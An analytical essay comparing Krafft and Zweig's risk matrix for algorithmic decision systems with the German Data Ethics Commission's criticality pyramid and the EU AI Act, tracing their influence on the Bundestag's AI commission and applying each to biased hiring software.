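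Krafft and colleagues also matched the first four classes to four kinds of accountability:

| Class | Kind of accountability | How it works | Example in the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Market | Dissatisfied customers leave | Clothes chosen and posted to customers, who return what they dislike |
| 1 | Outcome | Overseers test the system's overall results from outside | Advertisements in a search engine, which might favour the provider's own products |
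| 2 | Objective-based | Overseers verify what the system optimises and how well | Selection of job applicants |
| 3 | Process | Overseers examine the data, the training and the route to each decision | Detection of breast cancer in medical images |

Objective-based accountability hardly works with people, since nobody can check a recruiter's true motives. It can be easier to apply to software, because overseers can inspect the statistical model and the training data, or test whether the system has a required property.

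The paper also moved some of the boundaries. The discussion of class 4 now includes aiming political advertisements at small groups of voters, which some people want to ban, alongside autonomous weapons. In class 3, explainable methods were compulsory in 2019, but in 2020 they only "may" be required. This makes the cancer example easier to accommodate, because image recognition usually relies on neural networks, which are hard to explain. According to Krafft and colleagues, systems that detect cancer find more of the real cases than doctors do but also raise many more false alarms, so human experts have to check the positive results.

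### Who decides where a system belongs

Krafft and Zweig admit that two sensible people can put the same system in different places on the matrix. They note that the Chinese government would have placed its own score much further to the left because it saw great benefits for society. They propose workshops where consumer advocates, social media companies, start-ups, politicians and legal scholars would place examples on the matrix together and work out the detailed duties. By the end, the participants should largely agree.

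Workshops can clear up misunderstandings and bring in facts such as the evacuation problem. I doubt they can settle disagreements about values, and the result will depend on who is invited.

Experts can differ widely on how strictly to regulate hiring software. Krafft and colleagues put it in class 2, while Orwat, Folberth and colleagues, in *Risikoregulierung der KI* (2020), called for moratoriums in fields where people depend heavily on the outcome, including personnel decisions.

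Orwat's group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) was commenting on the European Commission's plans for AI, but its arguments also apply to the matrix. Regulators of chemicals can often draw on settled scientific knowledge about harm, but the harms from decision systems range from lost opportunities to humiliation and pressure to conform, and people disagree about what dignity or fairness requires. The group argues that this variety makes it hard to sort systems into risk classes, and that even a class for harmless systems would leave regulators very unsure. How many wrong judgements a society should accept is a political choice, on which scientists can only advise.

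Krafft and colleagues agree with much of this. They write that how to handle a risk depends on social values, which even a full audit cannot settle. The two groups differ mainly on the order of steps. Orwat's group wants democratic decisions, in which those affected take part, before risk regulation begins. The 2019 study recommends testing the matrix in workshops first and creating the legal basis afterwards. That is a reasonable way to develop a tool, but a workshop has no mandate to decide which risks everyone else must bear. For class 4, Krafft and Zweig did call for new democratic procedures, but they left open who would make the decision.

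The borders between the classes raise a more practical problem. Krafft and colleagues say that a risk matrix is not meant to supply hard thresholds and cannot replace a close look at each case, yet the duties change in steps. A company whose system falls just inside class 3 has to hand over training data that it could keep to itself in class 2. Operators will dispute that border, and the matrix gives a regulator little basis for defending its decision in court.

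### The dispute over an "Algorithmen-TÜV"

Krafft and Zweig reject the frequent calls from politicians and journalists for an algorithmic equivalent of the TÜV, which inspects German cars for roadworthiness. An inspector can approve a car without knowing where its owner will drive, but an algorithm's risk depends on its use. The same recommender may be harmless in a clothes shop and dangerous in an election. They therefore object to approving a product in isolation, but they support a public agency that would enforce transparency duties for decision systems and carry out some of the checks.

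The lawyer Ferdinand Müller, the computer scientist Martin Schüßler and the biologist Elsa Kirchner make the opposing case. It is more modest than the title of Müller's *Ein KI-TÜV für Europa* ("An AI TÜV for Europe") suggests, because the article describes another risk matrix and no inspection body. A companion paper, *Die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Müller, Schüßler and Kirchner, 2020), lists a supervisory authority, special certificates and tests before a system's introduction among the possible measures. It also cites a survey in which most respondents wanted a special testing body, but the survey was done for the TÜV association, which is hardly neutral on that question.

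But their matrix does offer an argument for inspection. One axis measures the risk of the application. The other measures the risk of the system itself, based on whether it is biased, opaque or liable to change during use. A dating app may be very opaque, but it is still in the green area because little is at stake. COMPAS starts in the red. Müller reports that researchers reduced its bias and made it easier to follow by using fewer of its 137 variables, which could in theory move such a system into the yellow. An inspector could check such improvements. They would have less effect on a system's position in Krafft and Zweig's 2019 matrix, because a defendant would still face the same possible sentence and have the same chances of review.

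Even so, separating the system from its use only works up to a point. Bias depends on whom the system judges, so a test on one population may reveal nothing about another. Müller and colleagues also point out that nobody can guarantee that a system that keeps learning will still work as it did when it passed its first test. Inspecting such a system only once, before launch, would have limited value. The two camps are closer than the slogan implies, and repeatedly testing the software in actual use would meet the main concerns of both.

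### Models without a fixed use

The procedure starts from a particular use, which is a problem for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The same model can suggest a birthday present and rank job applicants, so it has no single place on the matrix.

The obvious solution is to classify each use separately, as Krafft and Zweig do with recommenders. A chatbot that an employer uses to rank applicants would then be in class 2, like any other software for selecting applicants. But the employer would have to describe the training data, which only the model's maker knows. The duties would have to be split between the two companies, and the 2019 study does not explain how.

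One could also apply the worst-case rule to the language model itself. Since somebody could use the model for almost anything, it would fall into class 3 or 4 for every use, even the search for a birthday present, which would defeat the purpose of a graded scheme. The 2019 version of class 3 would also exclude it outright, because language models are neural networks.

Classifying systems by use is therefore the better option, but it depends on somebody noticing when the use changes. The study contains an early example in YouTube's automatic video suggestions. These are a minor nuisance for adults, who can click away, but they could do much more harm when parents put toddlers in front of them, because toddlers can't. The software and the data are the same in both cases. With a chatbot, any employee can change the use by typing a new request, and the regulator may never hear of it.

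General-purpose models also make it harder to get a second opinion. Krafft and Zweig wanted competing providers to use different systems, so that a person misjudged by one could turn to another. If several employers rank applicants with the same model, a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere and meet the same error again. An assessor who only counts the providers would miss this and place the system too high on the matrix, as if review were easier than it is.

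## How far the commission took up graded regulation

Zweig showed the commission the risk matrix less than three weeks after its first meeting. Zweig, in *Black Box Analysen zur Kontrolle von ADM-Systemen*, a handout for a later talk to the members, dates the presentation to 14 October 2018, at the first closed working meeting. (The handout also gives the year once as 2019, which must be a misprint.)

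The first handout from the Algorithm Accountability Lab fits her account of that talk, since its chart already has five zones, graded much like the later classes.

In the later talk, Zweig discussed the practical side of black-box analysis, including its cost. The 2017 study of Google had cost about 120,000 euros, including 45,000 for reusable software. She estimated that testing the search engine all year round would cost 75,000 euros a year, enough for a state media authority to hire a data scientist. She also told the members that publishing a system's code is often harmful, because it exposes business secrets and helps people manipulate the system. Testers need unlimited access through accounts that the provider cannot recognise as tests. Facebook did not allow this, for what Zweig called good reasons. It also had no interface that let users donate only the political advertisements they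 saw, so they would have had to hand over their whole news feed.

The commission returned to the subject on 10 February 2020. The Bundestag's agenda, *Die 18. Sitzung der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), lists two hours of public talks on classification, bias, a "risk-class model" and the control of algorithms. Zweig is the first of five speakers. The others are Roberto Zicari of the Z-Inspection initiative, Rebekka Weiß of Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch and Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv. Zweig had worked with both AlgorithmWatch and vzbv, so her approach was well represented.

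The questions and discussion took place after the public had left, so the agenda shows that the members were due to hear about risk classes from Zweig, but not how they responded. In the same closed session they were to discuss how to draft the report's general chapters, so the talks were well timed to influence the text.

### What the commission recommended

The recommendations closest to Zweig's proposals are on page 64 of the final report, and Schröder and Röspel reprint them. The commission wanted Germany to press for a common EU strategy on the risks of AI, with suitable certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. It warned against treating all AI systems as suspect and wanted to restrict requirements to high-risk applications. It also wanted any demands for transparency and traceability to depend on how critical the system is in the particular use.

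The commission recommends graded regulation that, like Zweig's, starts from how a system is used. But the recommendation contains no classes or axes and does not define "high-risk". Krafft and Zweig's duties already apply to search engines in class 1 and to software that selects applicants in class 2. The commission's rule would exempt both if "high-risk" began at class 3, but would be almost the same as Krafft and Zweig's if it began at class 1.

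The commission also recommended simple labels, for example on chatbots, and explanations in plain language. Its project group on business suggested an international classification of AI products modelled on the energy label for electrical appliances. This fits poorly with grading by use, because a fridge needs roughly the same electricity in any kitchen, while the risk of a recommender system depends on what it is used for.

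The report is stricter about public authorities. Where the law gives officials discretion, a court must be able to review their reasons. The commission concluded that authorities may use AI for such decisions only if it reveals the considerations behind them, and that neural networks and learning systems did not yet do so. This restriction resembles Krafft and Zweig's class 3, but the commission derived it from the constitutional right to go to court. It also rules out more systems, since Krafft and Zweig would accept some learned ones, such as a single decision tree.

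The commission thought software that only advises officials might need a legal basis if they typically follow its advice, because the recommendation itself then becomes a burden on the citizen. Somebody would have to measure how often officials follow the software's recommendations. Checking the decisions that humans make with the machine's help, as Zweig advised, would produce this evidence.

Schröder also rated how far the commission had met the demands of his trade union, ver.di. He gave it full marks on the demand for a compulsory check for dangers before anyone uses AI. That rating looks generous, since the commission recommended requirements only for high-risk applications.

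The project group on work, education and research referred to the grading model of the Data Ethics Commission, a separate body that advised the federal government, and not to Zweig's. In a summary that the Bundestag published in September 2020, the group suggested that companies could use something like that model's criticality levels, with an added way of weighing the benefits for everyone in the company. According to a footnote, grading AI systems by criticality was disputed both in the group and in the AI commission as a whole.

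The group had fewer reservations about rules for personnel software. It wanted people to continue making the decisions, providers and employers to rule out systematic discrimination, and those affected to learn what data the system uses, for what purpose and with what logic. It also wanted to bar personnel departments from using data that people fundamentally cannot control. Employees and their representatives, it said, should have a say from the time a system's aims are defined, which is where Zweig's chain of responsibilities starts.

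### The dispute over new rules

Supporters of graded rules can argue that existing law is hard to enforce. German law already forbids employers to reject people because of their sex or age, but an applicant rejected by software can hardly prove that this was the reason. Duties to disclose information and permit tests would produce the evidence, and grading those duties would limit the cost, as Zweig also told the members.

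One argument against graded regulation is that much law already applies to AI. The commission's report cites data protection, equal treatment, product liability and many other rules, as well as special regimes for medical devices and road traffic. A general scheme could therefore classify a diagnostic program a second time, by different criteria. The project group on work added that legislators cannot foresee every use, because the technology changes too fast and serves too many purposes. It wanted legislators to set the essential conditions and let employers and works councils settle the details.

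Sascha Stowasser, an expert on work design, told the same group in January 2020 that existing health and safety law was enough for AI. Employers already have to assess the dangers of each work process, and he thought only the technical rules needed updating, for instance for smart glasses. The group on business discussed calls for "sandboxes" in which companies could try out ideas quickly (Bundestag, *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse*, 2019). One objection to grading by harm alone is that a dangerous system may also do a great deal of good. Krafft and Zweig allow for this only in class 4, where a provable benefit can lift the ban.

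The objection about existing law is strongest in fields such as medicine, where a specialised authority already examines products. It is weaker for recruitment, where no authority routinely inspects the software. Stowasser's point about health and safety law does not fill that gap, because that law protects people at work and does not cover rejected applicants.

It is unclear who took which side. The footnote on criticality gives no names, and the project groups' summaries present only the majority view, with dissenting opinions held back for the final report. The business group's summary does record a minority, but on subsidies, which it wanted the state to limit to AI that serves the common good. Röspel (2020), in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, said only that the members had sometimes argued. Schröder and Röspel's total of 71 dissenting opinions does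 not show whether Zweig signed one, and no dissent by her on risk classes is documented.

### Zweig's matrix or the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid?

The Data Ethics Commission presented its report on 23 October 2019. Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020), which counts 75 recommendations in it, called it an important contribution. The report sorts algorithmic systems into a pyramid with five levels, according to how severe the possible harm is and how likely it is to occur:

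- Level 1 covers systems with little or no potential for harm, which need no special rules.
- At level 2, operators have duties such as transparency and publishing a risk assessment.
- Level 3 can add official approval before use.
- Level 4 can add continuous supervision, for example through a live interface for the authorities.
- At level 5 the potential for harm is unacceptable, and the state bans the system completely or in part.

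Judging by the names used, the pyramid is more likely to have influenced the Bundestag's commission. The project group on work cites it, and according to the same summary, the full commission evaluated the Data Ethics Commission's results. The recommendation on page 64 names neither source but uses the pyramid's central term, criticality.

Zweig had shown the members a chart with five zones a year before the pyramid appeared, so she could have influenced them, but the timing doesn't prove that she did. The principle of grading by risk was also older than both schemes, since EU law already sorted medical devices into risk classes.

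A feature that the commission could have found only in Zweig's work would be better evidence of her influence. The five levels do not qualify, because the pyramid has them too. The best candidate is the matrix's second axis, the chance of review, which the pyramid lacks, but the recommendation on page 64 does not include it.

Two smaller resemblances are also inconclusive. The commission's phrase "transparency and traceability" resembles the title of the 2019 study. But Krafft and Zweig distinguish between giving information and letting an overseer check it, while in the commission's chapter on ethics traceability is one aspect of transparency. The rule against personnel data that people cannot control is similar to Zweig's objection to the questions about parents and siblings in COMPAS. But Zweig was not in the group that wrote the rule, and the group may have been thinking of software that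 analyses applicants' voices or faces.

Zweig may also have had an indirect influence, through the pyramid. Klaus Müller, then head of vzbv, sat on the Data Ethics Commission while his organisation was commissioning and publishing the study of the matrix. He could easily have brought it to his colleagues' attention, but it would take a citation or a participant's account to provide evidence that he did.

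### The route to the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's White Paper on AI, *Weissbuch Zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), also mentions the five levels of the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid by name. The Bundestag's commission wanted Germany to help develop this White Paper further. The European Commission proposed a simpler scheme, with binding requirements only for high-risk uses, and it always classed recruitment as high-risk. In April 2021 it followed this with a draft law that had four levels of risk.

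The later work most similar to Zweig's matrix is a German commentary on that draft, *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, which Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel wrote for the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of AI experts. They measure criticality by the possible harm to people and important legal interests, and by how much freedom individuals have in choosing and using the system. They also concentrate on decision systems that learn. They consider such a rating necessary but insufficient, because many harms are hard to foresee, and therefore want monitoring during use and quick, simple complaint procedures.

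Their paper also lists the draft law's criteria for judging whether further uses are high-risk. One is how far the people affected depend on the result, which is close to Zweig's second axis. But dependence is an obvious thing for a regulator to consider, and no source here traces the criterion to her. According to the final Act's recitals (Universität Potsdam edition, 2025), common rules should take account of the ethics guidelines written by the EU's own expert group. The sources used here link the pyramid to the White Paper, but they don't link Zweig to the Act.

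| | Krafft and Zweig | Data Ethics Commission | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Five (0 to 4) | Five (1 to 5) | Four, plus separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Criteria | Total harm and the chance of review | Severity and likelihood of harm | Listed practices and uses, chosen for their danger to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who assigns the level | Workshops suggested, final authority left open | Legislators set the thresholds, developers and operators assess their own systems | EU legislators write the lists, providers determine whether their system is on them |
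| Duties | From disclosure and outside tests to full inspection | From transparency to prior approval and constant supervision | From notices to users to risk management, data checks, documentation and human oversight |
| Bans | Class 4, unless the benefit provably outweighs the risk | Level 5, complete or partial | Listed practices, including some forms of social scoring |

Suppose a company buys software that scores a thousand applicants, and a recruiter reads only the hundred applications with the highest scores. The software has learned from past hiring decisions and gives women lower scores, as Amazon's abandoned tool did.

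Krafft and colleagues would put the software in class 2. The company would have to disclose which features the software uses and where its data came from. Overseers could send it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, compare the scores and recalculate the claimed quality. They would probably find the bias, but perhaps only after the company had rejected many women.

The pyramid does not assign the software a fixed level, but level 3 seems appropriate because losing a job opportunity is a significant harm and would affect many people. An authority could then examine the software before the company used it. This would protect the first applicants better than class 2 would, but it would delay every employer, including those whose software is fair.

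The AI Act lists the selection of applicants as a high-risk use, so there is little doubt about how to classify this system. The Act exempts some systems that only do minor preparatory work, but not those that profile people, as this one does. The provider must examine the training data for bias, document the system and design it so that humans can oversee it. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the software, and people significantly affected by the decision can demand an explanation. But the provider normally certifies its own hiring software, without an outside inspector. If it overlooks the bias, the error may be discovered only when an authority investigates or an applicant complains.

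The list solves the problem of where to draw the borders in Krafft and Zweig's matrix, because a company can look up whether its use is covered. Both German proposals did more than the list to guarantee that someone independent tests the system.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first bans have applied since February 2025. Under the original timetable, the duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Unless they have been postponed, these duties already apply to employers and their suppliers.

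As an EU regulation, the Act is directly binding in Germany, but the country needs its own law to give authorities the power to enforce it. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), dates from 9 March 2026. The committee on digital affairs reported on it on 10 June in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), clearing the way for the final votes in the chamber. It is unclear from these papers whether the bill had become law by the end of the year.
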